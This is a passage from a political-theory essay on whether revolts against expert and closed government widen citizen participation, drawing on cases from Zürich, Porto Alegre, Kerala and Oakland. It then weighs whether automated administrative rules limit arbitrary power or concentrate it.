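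The best evidence in these presidents' defence is Venezuela's communal councils. A 2006 law let 200 to 400 families in a city neighbourhood, or as few as 20 in the countryside, form a council. All residents over 15 could attend its assembly, which chose local projects such as a water pipe or a road repair and elected neighbours to manage the money. Venezuelans formed thousands of councils within a couple of years. Surveys at the time suggested that around a third of adults had taken part, a share very few democracies have ever matched, and that poorer people were well represented.

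But most of the money came from the national government, and a commission appointed by the president registered the councils, so a neighbourhood that wanted its pipe needed the approval of people who answered to Chávez. It could decide where the pipe went, but it had no right to next year's funds and no say over the size of the national budget for councils. Pettit requires that influence not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office, and the councils' influence depended on almost exactly that. In Porto Alegre, the Brazilian city known for participatory budgeting, residents at least discussed revenue that the city itself controlled.

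Opponents of the government could form councils too, and some did, but supporters took part much more often, and people knew that the state had recently kept a list of its critics. The councils could not block a decree or a judicial appointment. They also received money and tasks that might otherwise have gone to elected mayors and governors, some of them from the opposition. The councils gave residents real control over small local decisions, but they also freed the president from one of the few remaining limits on larger ones.

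A better law could have kept the meetings, guaranteed each council a share of revenue based on population, and had an independent body register the councils. Chávez would then have been paying for councils that were free to campaign against him, which may be why he did not do this.

### Experts were seldom the main target

Most of these revolts were against parties and courts rather than technocrats. Fujimori closed Congress but relied on economists, and his constitution kept the central bank autonomous. Correa, who had a doctorate in economics, filled his government with academics and built up a powerful planning ministry. Bukele targeted judges, prosecutors and the old parties.

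Chávez fought experts at the state oil company, whose managers claimed to run it on merit and resented political appointments. Many of them joined the national strike of December 2002, which aimed to force him out, and he dismissed about 18,000 employees. Any elected government would have had trouble keeping managers who had shut down its main source of income. But the company lost much of its engineering knowledge, and Chávez gained direct use of its revenue, which helped pay for the social programmes and the councils.

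Mexico is the clearest case. In late 2024 Congress abolished seven autonomous agencies, including the energy and telecommunications regulators, the competition authority, and the bodies that measured poverty and enforced the right to public information. López Obrador had called such agencies expensive and said they served private interests. He was partly right, in that their members came from a narrow professional class and few voters could have named one.

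Ordinary Mexicans gained no vote over any of these powers, which went to other public bodies. The national statistics institute, which is itself autonomous, took over measuring poverty, so that job passed from one group of experts to another. Competition cases went to a new commission that kept some technical independence but sits under the economy ministry. The energy ministry absorbed much of the energy regulators' work.

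The clearest loss concerns public information. Anyone can still ask a Mexican ministry for a document free of charge. If the ministry refused, people used to be able to appeal to an institute it did not control. Appeals about federal ministries now go to a body inside the anti-corruption ministry, whose head the president appoints.

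## Cases where taking decisions back from experts widened participation

Mexico's voters gained no say over the powers that Congress took from the country's autonomous agencies. Elsewhere, people have taken decisions away from a closed group and kept some of them. These cases are the best evidence against the premise that revolts against expert rule usually strengthen executives. The groups that lost control included politicians with business empires in Zürich, budget officials in Brazil and India, medical researchers in the United States, and police departments in California. By contrast, 150 citizens drafted France's climate policy, but the executive kept the final word.

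### Zürich and the Swiss referendum

In the 1860s a small liberal elite ran the canton of Zürich through ordinary elections. Its leading figure, Alfred Escher, sat in the national parliament for 34 years. For part of that time he also served in the cantonal government and headed several railway companies, according to Chronik Bäretswil's *Bundesverfassung 1874* (2024). He helped found a bank, an insurer and the national technical university, and he filled other posts with men he trusted. Escher's circle thought ordinary people were too dull to have much of a say, although its rule was not technocracy in the strict sense.

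Swissinfo's *How a Zurich epidemic helped to birth Swiss direct democracy* attributes the Zurich revolt to an economic downturn, a growing democratic movement and cholera. The epidemic killed 481 people in 1867, and many of the rich fled the city. Karl Bürkli, a member of the cantonal parliament, attacked the "aristocracy of wealth", and his ally Friedrich Locher ran a campaign that Swissinfo places between populism and slander. That December, Bürkli delivered a petition for a new constitution with 30,000 signatures. Fewer than 300,000 people lived in the canton and only men could vote, so the signers were probably close to half the electorate.

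Voters approved the new constitution by a clear majority on 18 April 1869. The Spectator, a London weekly, explained the new rules that December. If 5,000 people supported a proposal, the canton had to hold a popular vote on it. The cantonal parliament could give its opinion and offer a modified version, but it could not prevent the vote. Citizens also voted every spring and autumn on the laws the parliament had passed.

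Other cantons copied Zürich, and the national constitution followed. Swiss citizens have been able to demand a vote on a federal law since 1874 and to propose constitutional amendments since 1891. Today opponents of a new law can force a vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and the question is whether to accept the law. Presidents such as Rafael Correa, by contrast, called referendums when it suited them and wrote the questions themselves.

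Locher's methods were as populist as those of many presidents, but the movement wrote its gains into rules that anyone could use, including its opponents. The movement did have leaders, and the Canton of Zurich's constitutional history titles one chapter on the drafting "A Winterthur clique leads the way", referring to the canton's second city. But once the constitution was in force, the clique also needed the voters' consent for its laws.

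These powers belonged only to men for a century. In 1959 male voters rejected women's suffrage in federal elections by about two to one in a referendum, and they accepted it only in 1971. A parliament could probably have acted sooner. *Die Züricher Volksbewegung und die neue Züricher Verfassung*, in Die Grenzboten, reported that observers disagreed from the start about whether the referendum held back progress. The referendum also favours groups that can afford to collect signatures, because the government has reason to negotiate with them before it drafts a law.

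### Porto Alegre's budget

In Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.3 million people in southern Brazil, neighbourhoods used to need a friendly politician to get a street paved. Melgar's *A Time of Closure?* describes the local politics as highly clientelistic, meaning that politicians exchanged public works for votes. Officials prepared the budget and the elected city chamber approved it. In 1989 a new mayor from the left-wing Workers' Party invited residents to help decide how the city would spend its investment money.

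Each year residents met in open district assemblies, ranked what they needed and elected delegates. A citywide council of elected residents then divided the money, using a published formula that favoured populous districts and those with the worst services. City engineers checked whether each project was feasible. The mayor sent the result to the city chamber, which kept the legal power to change it but rarely changed much. Wages and running costs took up most of the budget, so residents decided on a fairly small part of it.

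The number of people who took part in deciding the city's budget rose from fewer than 1,000 a year in 1990 to about 40,000 in 1999, according to the World Economic Forum's *This city's budget is decided by its citizens* (2018). By 1997 sewer and water connections had risen from 75% to 98%, the number of schools had quadrupled, and the city was building five times as much road in poor neighbourhoods. These figures only compare one city before and after the change, and a mayor from the Workers' Party might have spent more on sewers anyway.

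Comparisons across many cities help with this problem. Sónia Gonçalves followed Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004 and found that those with participatory budgeting put a larger share of their spending into sanitation and health. Infant deaths also fell by roughly one or two for every 1,000 babies. Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler studied Brazil's largest cities over 20 years and found a similar link, which grew much stronger the longer a programme ran. Competent or left-wing governments may explain some of the difference, because cities did not adopt participatory budgeting at random. But a one-off effect of electing a new mayor would not normally keep growing for years.

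More than 2,700 governments have introduced some version of participatory budgeting, according to the World Resources Institute's *Porto Alegre*, but Porto Alegre did not keep it. The Workers' Party never made the process legally binding, partly because its supporters wanted residents to stay free to rewrite the rules, so it depended on the mayor's support. The party had begun paying less attention to it by the 2000s and lost the 2004 election. Melgar (2015), in *The Perilous Paths of Deeper Democracy*, traces how a series of conservative governments then weakened the process. The city eventually suspended it, and residents had no legal right to object.

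Lefebvre notes in *Changing Urban Movements Repertoires Following the Erosion of Porto Alegre's Participatory Budgeting* that many other Brazilian cities have also adopted participatory budgeting. Porto Alegre's residents had real power over the budget for about 15 years, but their influence was never unconditioned in Pettit's sense, because a mayor could end it.

### Kerala's plan funds

India's states write development plans that set out their spending on areas such as roads, farming and clinics. In Kerala, which then had about 30 million people, officials in the capital largely decided what went into the plan. Constitutional amendments in 1992 and two state laws in 1994 created stronger local governments but gave them little money to spend.

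A left-wing coalition won the state election in 1996. That July it decided to give 35% to 40% of the plan's funds to local governments, according to DMEO (2019), an Indian government evaluation office. The State Planning Board, the expert body that had run central planning, led the campaign to transfer much of that work to local governments. Most of the money came with conditions. Local governments had to spend at least 30% on productive sectors such as farming, no more than 30% on infrastructure, and at least 10% on programmes for women.

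Residents listed their needs at the *gram sabha*, an assembly open to every voter in a village or ward. According to *People’s planning, Kerala’s dilemma*, the village council turned the lists into a plan, a higher tier coordinated and checked it, and a district committee approved it. More than two million people came to the first round of assemblies. Activists from a popular science movement, the Kerala Sasthra Sahitya Parishad, helped run the campaign, and retired engineers and other professionals volunteered to check the plans.

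The new local governments needed this help. In their first year they had received 2.12 billion rupees in unconditional funds to spend on local plans, but none prepared one. Most split the money equally among their members, who spent it mainly on roads. Without public meetings and people who knew how to draft a plan, the transfer had given power to local politicians rather than residents.

Patrick Heller, K. N. Harilal and Shubham Chaudhuri later surveyed politicians, officials and activists in 72 of Kerala's village governments. Most respondents thought that services had improved and that women and lower castes had more of a voice. These were opinions, some from people with a stake in the campaign, so they are weaker evidence than Brazil's figures on infant deaths.

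Kerala's reform outlived the government that started it. The coalition lost power in May 2001, and *Five Years of Participatory Planning in Kerala* (2002) reported that the new government would keep the participatory format with some changes. The campaign continued less intensely. In August 2026, Kerala's local government minister opened a year of 30th-anniversary events intended to bring more young people into local democracy, according to South First's *People’s Plan at 30* (2026).

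### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the 1980s two groups of American experts decided which AIDS drugs patients could take. Researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) designed the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether the results justified approval. Patients could take an experimental drug only by joining a trial, in which they might receive a placebo. Many trials excluded people taking other medicines, which very sick people usually needed.

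The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in early 1987. Issues in Science and Technology's *AIDS and Objectivity* says that conflicts around the drug later transformed how the agency operates. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters, but they did not yet have any influence on the scientific questions.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how AIDS activists gained a say in how clinical trials were run. They taught themselves virology, statistics and the language of trial design until researchers had to take their criticisms seriously. They also spoke for the patients whom every trial needed to recruit. They tied their ethical objections to objections about method. If a trial offered dying people a placebo and banned their other medicines, some would swap pills or lie about what they were taking, which would spoil the data.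 Scientists were already arguing about whether trials should use carefully selected patients or the messier population that doctors actually treat. The activists backed the second approach, so they had allies inside medicine from the beginning.

By the early 1990s activists had seats and votes on the committees of the main NIH trials network. Researchers loosened their entry rules, and the FDA let more patients take promising drugs outside trials. It also began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as blood counts, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer. The FDA kept the final decision on every drug, so the activists had binding power only on the research committees.

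A few dozen activists did most of the technical work. The best known were educated white men, and Epstein describes the tensions that arose as they became experts and grew apart from other activists. Faster approval also meant approving drugs on weaker evidence, which some activists later regretted. Conservatives who wanted lighter drug regulation for other reasons gave the activists some help, and drug companies also gained from the changes. Still, the activists won by learning the science, and this is the only one of these cases in which outsiders defeated scientists on a scientific question.

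### Oakland and the cameras

Of these cases, licence-plate readers are the closest to automated administration. Cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and stores the numbers in a database that police can search. Police departments have often acquired such equipment without asking anyone.

In 2018, Oakland, California, took part of the decision to adopt surveillance technology away from its police. Under the city's ordinance, a department that wants a new surveillance technology must write a policy for using it, take the policy to a Privacy Advisory Commission of residents for a recommendation, and then win approval from the elected council. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, called this "reclaiming local control". The department must also report to the council every year on how it used the technology.

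In 2025 the Oakland police proposed a larger contract with the camera company Flock Safety. The commission declined to endorse it, and two commissioners resigned over what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. More than 100 people signed up to speak at a committee meeting in November, most of them opposed, and the committee split 2–2, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The full council approved the contract 7–1 in December. It covered two years of 290 plate readers, 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and links to privately owned cameras, according to Piedmont Exedra.

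Eight months later, nobody had signed the Flock contract. The council authorises such contracts, but the city administrator's office signs them. In Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter guessed that the police were running the existing readers under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. The additional cameras and links had not arrived. Neither side in the council chamber had asked for this result, which an unelected office had produced without public explanation.

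Oakland's residents therefore had little power to block the cameras, but they had unusually good information about them. The police report for 2025 listed about 638 million plate captures, or roughly 6,000 a day for each camera, and showed that dozens of other agencies could search them. The commission examined the report in public in June 2026.

Elsewhere in 2026, some local governments kept their contracts for Flock cameras and others did not. Alameda County, which includes Oakland, extended its contract by 3 votes to 2 on 30 June, according to KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026). Oklahoma City renewed in August despite widespread opposition, but imposed new oversight on the company for the first time, according to Smothers's *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (2026). In September the small city of Albany, California, let its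 contract lapse and rejected a replacement with fewer cameras. Aleksey's *Flock is out* (2026) described residents' fears about privacy and immigration enforcement.

A majority of San Diego's council voted in June 2026 to keep the city's automated license plate readers, but on 16 November the council voted unanimously to end their use, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). Hindmon and Rusch (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* that several members had switched sides as concern grew about privacy and police abuse. The mayor could veto the decision, but a unanimous council has more than enough votes to override him.

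These councils took power from police departments, which are part of the executive, and gave it to legislatures. Residents gained a public vote that they could try to influence, and they get another chance every few years when contracts expire. San Francisco's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026).

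### France's climate convention

The French government planned to raise its carbon tax in 2018, but the yellow vest protests forced it to back down. President Emmanuel Macron responded by having 150 people chosen by lot to write a fair climate policy. They met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, with around 130 experts to advise them and lawyers to draft their ideas. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

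The members refused to propose a national carbon tax, although experts repeatedly recommended one. Their 149 proposals included compulsory insulation of homes and a ban on advertising highly polluting goods. Macron rejected three proposals outright, and the Senate blocked a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution.

Accounts differ on what happened to the rest. In early 2021 the government said it had implemented 75 proposals, about half, and was working on 71 more, according to an article in Modern Ghana. Members of the convention rated its response poorly. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, later found that the government had carried out 20% of the recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. The government had favoured incentives over regulation, and more detailed proposals had fared better.

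The French Citizens' Convention for Climate has a better record than its reputation suggests, and some of its proposals were new to French political debate. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, instead treats it as a warning about promises that a state cannot keep. Both views can be right, because the citizens had considerable influence but could only complain when the government chose which proposals to weaken. Some members of parliament suspected that the president was using the convention to bypass them, which is a reasonable worry about any assembly that a president convenes.

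### What the successes shared

Five conditions seem to separate the cases where citizens gained lasting power from those where they lost it or never had it:

1. Binding authority: officials had to act on the citizens' decision, or at least could not act without it.
2. A fixed place in law: a new leader could not end the arrangement just by losing interest.
3. Funds: citizens had money to allocate, or could withhold it.
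4. Access to information: they could learn what officials knew and check what officials did.
5. Independent organisation: they had groups of their own that did not owe their existence to the leader.

| Case | Binding authority | Place in law | Funds | Information | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zürich | Yes | Yes, in the constitution | Partly: campaigners pay for signature drives | Yes: voters see the bill | Yes |
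| Porto Alegre, 1989–2004 | In practice | No | Yes: investment money | Yes | Partly: many local groups were close to the ruling party |
| Kerala | Yes, within conditions | Yes | Yes: over a third of plan funds | Partly | Partly: the science movement |
| AIDS activists | On research committees only | Partly | No public money | Yes, largely self-taught | Yes |
| Oakland | Yes for the council, no for the commission | Yes | Yes: the council approves contracts | Yes | Yes |
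| French convention | No | No | For its meetings only | Yes | No |

The most useful comparison is between Kerala and Porto Alegre, where left-wing parties gave citizens control of substantial public funds and later lost elections. Kerala's local governments had a basis in the national constitution and in state law, and the next government kept them. Porto Alegre's assemblies had no such legal basis, and later mayors let them decline. Law may not be the whole reason, since some opposition voters in Kerala also liked the reform, but a government that wanted to abolish it would have had to do so openly.

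Money and legal authority were not enough on their own to widen participation, as Kerala's local governments found when they divided up their first grants. The AIDS activists had almost no legal authority at the start, but they had organisation and knowledge, and researchers needed patients to enrol. Venezuela's communal councils had legal backing and a great deal of money, but they depended on the president for registration and funding.

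Experts also kept a role in the successful cases. Engineers checked projects in Porto Alegre, retired professionals did so in Kerala, and statisticians still analysed drug trials. Citizens took over setting aims and priorities, and sometimes challenged the technical advice. A populist leader who dismisses the experts removes people who could have helped citizens check the leader's claims.

These cases refute any claim that revolts against closed government must strengthen an executive. They are weaker evidence of how often such revolts do so, because the cases are famous partly for having succeeded, and nobody has a full count of the attempts. Most were local or concerned one policy area. Zürich is the only case in which a movement changed who makes the law in general, and at first only in that canton.

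These cases weaken one explanation for the premise, that no one who holds power will ever give it away. Porto Alegre's mayors and Kerala's ministers did. The budget assemblies made the Workers' Party more popular, according to the World Resources Institute, so sharing power can help a party at elections. The incentive lasts only as long as the party thinks sharing power helps it, which is a good reason to write the arrangement into law while it is still popular.

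### Are the participants too few?

The usual objection is that only a small, unrepresentative group takes part. Even at its height, participatory budgeting drew only about 3% of Porto Alegre's population in a year. In Oakland, about 100 people signed up to speak in a city of more than 400,000, and people with free evenings and strong opinions are not typical. Seven elected council members may have judged the city's mood better than the crowd in front of them. On this view, widening participation replaces one minority with another that is harder to vote out.

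The objection is strongest against the AIDS activists, who were neither elected nor randomly selected. It matters less in their case because the people affected were a fairly small group and the activists mostly asked for more options, which other patients were free to refuse. They could not have claimed the same right to set the health budget.

In Porto Alegre, participants were on average poorer and less educated than other residents, so the assemblies partly corrected a bias in ordinary politics. It is also fairer to compare the participants with the few dozen officials and councillors who had previously divided the money than with the whole city. Pettit asks whether everyone has an equal opportunity to influence a decision, and people who stay at home still have that opportunity. But attending meetings takes time, and a parent working night shifts in Porto Alegre could not realistically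 go.

Selection by lot deals with this better, since organisers can match the members to the population by age, education and region and pay them for their time. It creates a different problem, because the other 67 million French people took no part in the convention's discussions. Giraudet (2022) found that the members reached broad agreement among themselves but won little support from the wider public. However, about three-quarters of respondents in June 2020 polls approved the main proposals, though it is easier to approve proposals in a poll than to pay for measures such as home insulation.

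Zürich let a small group propose a measure and all voters decide on it. A campaign with 5,000 signatures did not need to be representative, because it still had to persuade a majority of the people who voted. Thousands of separate benefit claims or camera searches cannot each go to a referendum, so a small group has to do most of the monitoring. Other residents then need an easy way to find out what that group has approved and to overrule it.

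## Automated rules as a limit on arbitrary power or a tool of it

A government could take individual decisions away from officials and let software apply the same rule to everyone, rather than rely on citizens to monitor officials. Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that this would make citizens freer and more equal. If they are right, people may be better off when fewer officials use their own judgement, whoever leads the government.

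### The case against discretion

Sparks and Jayaram start from Pettit's idea that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere at will, even if he uses it kindly. Laws reduce domination by officials, who can no longer act simply as they wish. But someone has to decide what a law means in a particular case, and where the law is vague, the citizen still depends on what that person wants.

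Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a police search. Suppose officers may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", all citizens had an equal say in adopting that standard, and anyone can complain about a search. Because the standard is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer. Pettit would accept this much discretion if people can contest decisions, have good grounds to trust officials, share influence over the law equally, and live under laws based on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the person searched is still subject to the officer's will, and that governments struggle to meet these conditions, especially the one about trust.

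Pettit could also say that some discretion is unavoidable, because without officials to enforce the law, citizens would dominate each other. Sparks and Jayaram think automation makes this discretion avoidable. Software has no will, so on Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone. It gives the same answer to a rude applicant as to a polite one, and people who know the rule can plan around it.

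Sparks and Jayaram make a similar argument about equality. Officials have more power than other citizens, and an official who reads a rule in bad faith puts himself above the people he serves. A badly designed program may give unreasonable answers, but it has no ends of its own to pursue. The philosopher Niko Kolodny sees an advantage in inherited laws because the people who wrote them are dead and so are nobody's superiors, and Sparks and Jayaram apply the same reasoning to computers.

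The argument that automated rules limit arbitrary power has some appeal, given cases like the Dutch grants officials who gave girls less because they could sew, or the Venezuelan managers who looked up job applicants in a database of government critics. Its weakest step is the claim that automation removes discretion.

### Who writes the rule

Turning law into code shifts discretion to the designers, as happened at the Dutch student grants office. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) gives the example of a Belgian law that lets migrants apply for a residence permit from inside the country in "exceptional circumstances". The legislature deliberately kept the phrase vague so that officials could respond to unforeseen events. To automate the decision, programmers would have to list the circumstances in advance and choose the data to prove them. They would then be deciding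 who could apply, probably without ever meeting an applicant.

Designers can also produce rules that nobody intended. Idaho used a statistical formula to set care budgets for disabled adults. Smuha reports that an additional neurological impairment reduced one kind of budget by $8,095, and a high need for help with eating reduced it by $5,715. A caseworker would have seen that these people needed more money. The errors were discovered only after people whose budgets had fallen brought a class action. Under Pettit's definition, an accident like this is not domination, even though it harms the people affected.

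Sparks and Jayaram anticipate the objection that software merely does what the officials who commission it want. Their first reply is that people are better off under a general rule than under case-by-case decisions, even if the powerful wrote the rule in their own interest. They quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who points out that once rules are public, people "know exactly where they stand" and need not curry favour with anyone.

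Australia's Robodebt scheme is a counterexample, where automation served ministers in violation of the law. Its averaging rule treated everyone alike, yet people who had reported their income correctly could still receive debt notices. The benefit Lovett describes depends on the code matching the published law. Robodebt's code did not match it, so people who had followed the law could not have known where they stood.

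Sparks and Jayaram give a second, more careful reply. They accept that some automated systems only transmit their creators' will, such as a bank's lending software that customers can neither influence nor contest. They say automation reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept. They think automated systems could be "the ideal public servants" under those conditions.

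Robodebt does not refute this reply, because it did not meet the conditions. But the conditions are much the same as those Pettit sets for human officials, and they provide most of the protection for citizens. Automation adds a smaller benefit by reducing the influence of individual clerks. A leader who has taken over the courts and the legislature has removed most of the conditions, so Sparks and Jayaram's argument gives citizens no reason to welcome automation under him.

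Some philosophers also doubt that domination requires anyone's will. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower both men and women, but only his male victims could count on the authorities to punish him, so women have a lower standing even if no mugger appears. On this view, an automated rule can itself dominate people by giving them a lower status. Smuha offers a possible case. Several governments use software to predict child abuse, and a government hostile to gay people could add a registered same-sex partnership to the risk factors. The system would then treat those parents as inferior even if every clerk were impartial.

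### Mercy and blame

In 2006 Indiana launched a plan to outsource and automate eligibility checks for several welfare programmes, after two employees committed fraud. The state was therefore trying to remove the kind of discretion that Sparks and Jayaram distrust. The new system treated almost any departure from the application process, even a missed phone call, as a refusal to cooperate, and applicants lost their eligibility as a result. Caseworkers could not easily correct these decisions.

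The Dutch childcare benefit scandal is less clear-cut. The tax authority took an "all or nothing" approach to the law, so a parent who had acted in good faith but could not document part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. People chose that reading and could have applied it without a computer. Smuha argues that software makes a harsh reading harder to soften, because the clerk who sees the family's circumstances can no longer act on them.

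Clerks may show mercy mainly to people they like. The sociologist Max Weber described the conflict between rules and mercy in *Bureaucracy* (English translation, 1968). Democratic movements want equality before the law, which requires officials to follow rules without regard to the person. But when a particular case angers the public, people want justice for that person, and the rules get in the way. Weber thought formal equality served people without property especially badly, because they wanted the state to improve their chances in life. An appeal to a human official who must give reasons can preserve some mercy without leaving it to a clerk's whim, but it brings back some of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove.

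Sparks and Jayaram also worry that automation makes it harder for citizens to hold someone to blame. A citizen who suffers from a human official's decision can blame the official, who may feel it. They think this gives citizens a modest influence over officials and reminds both sides that they are equals. They compare a society without such blame to a marriage in which the partners share every decision fairly but are never ready to blame or resent each other, which seems to lack something essential. People can criticise software, but it makes little sense to resent it, and its designers can say they did not foresee the result. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters, since "society, after all, isn't like a marriage". It matters more if ministers can use automation to avoid responsibility for decisions.

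### Who controls the machine

Sparks and Jayaram value the impersonality of automated rules. Weber saw the same quality in human bureaucracies, but he called a bureaucracy "a power instrument of the first order" for whoever controls it. In his account, the individual official is a small cog who normally cannot start or stop the machine, which only the people at the top can do. *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909* reports him telling a meeting that year that no machinery in the world worked as precisely or as cheaply as this human machine. Software now makes many routine decisions more precisely and cheaply than a human bureaucracy does.

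The two views are compatible. Impersonal rules protect a citizen from the clerk at the counter but not from the person who sets the rules, and they help that person impose the same decisions at every counter. Whether she gains from automation depends on whether she has more reason to fear the clerk or the rule-maker. She may well gain in a well-run democracy with some prejudiced clerks, but she probably loses under a leader who wants to punish his opponents.

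Smuha's name for the second situation is algorithmic rule by law. Under the rule of law, the law restrains the government as well as the citizens, while under rule by law the government uses it mainly as an instrument. She describes five features of the algorithmic version:

- Officials treat applying the law as a technical problem, so efficiency crowds out justice.
- Programmers gain power over what the law means in practice.
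- The software applies rules rigidly, with no room for individual circumstances.
- Courts, legislatures and citizens struggle to hold anyone to account.
- A few people can quietly change the whole system at once.

Smuha chose her examples because they showed a danger to the rule of law, so they establish that the danger is real but cannot show how common it is. She does not claim that automation always endangers the rule of law, and she accepts that software can deter corrupt officials.

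Automation may also force governments to be clearer about what they want. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine software that keeps experimenting with tax rates to reduce inequality. Policymakers would first have to define the goal, choose which taxes the software could change and decide what data it could use. Mökander and Schroeder worry about so much central control, but they think citizens could debate an aim more easily once the government had stated it precisely.

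However, a government can write down its aims without publishing them. Poland's revenue administration uses a system called STIR to detect suspicious bank activity and can then freeze a company's accounts. Under the law that introduced STIR, anyone who discloses its algorithms or risk indicators without permission can go to prison for up to five years. The government has some reason for secrecy, since fraudsters could use this information to avoid detection. But companies have found that they cannot challenge the findings themselves, because they do not know how the system works.

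Secrecy can defeat a court case even where no law requires the secrecy. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the South Wales Police over facial recognition software that he thought might discriminate. The manufacturer would not release the details an expert needed to test it. The High Court found "an air of unreality" about the claim, partly because Bridges had no firm evidence of bias in the software. The Court of Appeal later disagreed and said the police should have considered the risk properly.

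### Three kinds of system

"Automation" covers systems that differ a good deal in who can change them and who would notice.

The most traditional kind of automated rule is fixed code, such as a formula that reduces a benefit by a set amount for each pound of income. If the government publishes the code, anyone with the skill to read it can compare it with the law and see what has changed since the last version.

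Other systems use a statistical score. A model trained on past cases scores each new case, and a threshold determines what action follows. Suppose an agency scores 100,000 benefit claims from 0 to 100 for risk of error and pauses payment on the 5,000 that score above 80. If a manager lowers the threshold to 70, the agency might pause 12,000, leaving 7,000 more households waiting for their money even though neither the law nor the model has changed.

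People steer an AI agent with instructions in ordinary language. An agent that reads a claimant's file, requests missing documents and makes a decision might be told to "accept any reasonable excuse for a late form". Someone who deletes that instruction makes the agency stricter in every later case. The table gives the answers one would usually expect, though contracts and internal rules can change them.

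| | Fixed, published code | Score with a threshold | AI agent with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Programmers, on the department's orders | Analysts can retrain the model, and a manager can move the threshold | Anyone with access to the instructions, or the company that supplies the model |
| How fast? | Days to months, depending on testing | Minutes for the threshold, longer for the model | Minutes |
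| How visibly? | Anyone can compare the versions | People may notice more refusals, but not the reason | Hardly at all, unless the agency must publish its instructions |

A change of this kind happened in the United States after Donald Trump first became president. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used an algorithmic tool to help decide whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. Trump ordered the agency to detain people whether or not they had a criminal record, and the agency removed the tool's option to recommend release. Overnight, Smuha writes, officials could get only a negative recommendation. The order already bound the officials, so the software was not the source of the policy. But an official who thought a particular person should go free could no longer get support from the tool.

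Sparks and Jayaram's argument fits fixed, published code best and an AI agent badly, because the agent has to interpret phrases such as "reasonable excuse" and may treat similar claimants differently. Its judgement could restore some of the leniency that rigid code removes. But that leniency would be set centrally, so whoever controlled the agent's instructions could withdraw it from everyone or from one group, as long as the agent obeyed.

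Publication makes a large difference for all three kinds. An agency could publish an agent's instructions and record every change, and most people would find them easier to understand than computer code. It could also keep fixed code secret, as the owners of such systems often have.

### How a hostile successor could use the system

Most governments that automate their administration are not planning to abuse it, but someone worse could inherit the system when they leave office. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models mathematically how easily a hostile successor could weaken democratic limits while appearing to follow the rules.

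The model concerns actions that are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. AI systems give uncertain answers, so a government that uses them has to add thresholds, written reasons and records to reach a definite result, either a pass or a flag. The successor can keep revising an action that the system flags until a version passes. For instance, he might want to investigate charities that criticise him. The system flags a rule that selects charities with political campaigns, so his staff try charities with foreign donors, then charities with foreign donors and late accounts. Eventually they find a version that passes and covers most of his critics.

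In an ordinary bureaucracy, a leader who wants to bend the rules would have to persuade many officials to read them selectively and give consistent reasons for doing so, and some of those officials might leak the plan. With a standardised automated review system, the leader's staff can learn what the system accepts and reuse the same approach in other agencies.

Repeated attempts matter a great deal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Peterson's formula has the same structure:

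p = 1 − exp(−(m + e·x·s))

Here p is the chance that a hostile successor finds at least one harmful action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter. The expression in the inner brackets is the expected number of such actions during his time of opportunity, and exp turns it into the chance of having none. The baseline m covers openings that would exist without the automated system. The scale x is the share of official decisions that go through the system, and s is how standardised its review is. Both range from 0 to 1. The exposure e, which depends on the safeguards, measures how much opportunity a large, standardised system creates.

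Peterson does not estimate these quantities from data. The values below are invented to show how the formula works, with m = 0.05.

| System | Exposure e | Scale x | Standardisation s | Expected successes | Chance p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and loosely standardised | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.13 | about 12% |
| Large and highly standardised | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.77 | about 54% |
| Large, with exposure halved | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.41 | about 34% |

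These chances assume that a hostile successor has taken office. If the chance of that were 10%, the overall risk from the large system would be about 5%.

Scale and standardisation increase each other's effects, and they also tend to rise together. Suppose an agency has 100,000 cases a year and enough staff to check 5,000 uncertain ones by hand. If it sends 20,000 cases through the AI system, staff can check a quarter of them. If it sends 80,000, they can check about 6%, and the system has to settle nearly all the rest by a standard rule. A government can reach this point without bad intentions, just by continuing to expand a system that saves money.

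### When standardisation stops helping

Standardisation also makes abuse harder, at least at first. Clear rules and good records let a court see what an official did and that it was unlawful. Peterson therefore adds a second route to democratic failure, open abuse that succeeds despite being clearly unlawful. Such abuse is less likely to succeed as standardisation rises, but each further step helps less because the first rules and records already catch the most blatant violations.

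Peterson's appendix gives a simple formula for open abuse. Suppose it succeeds half the time with no standardisation, and that its chances fall quickly as s rises (the formula is 0.5 × exp(−3s), again with invented numbers). Keeping m at 0.05 and e at 1, the results are:

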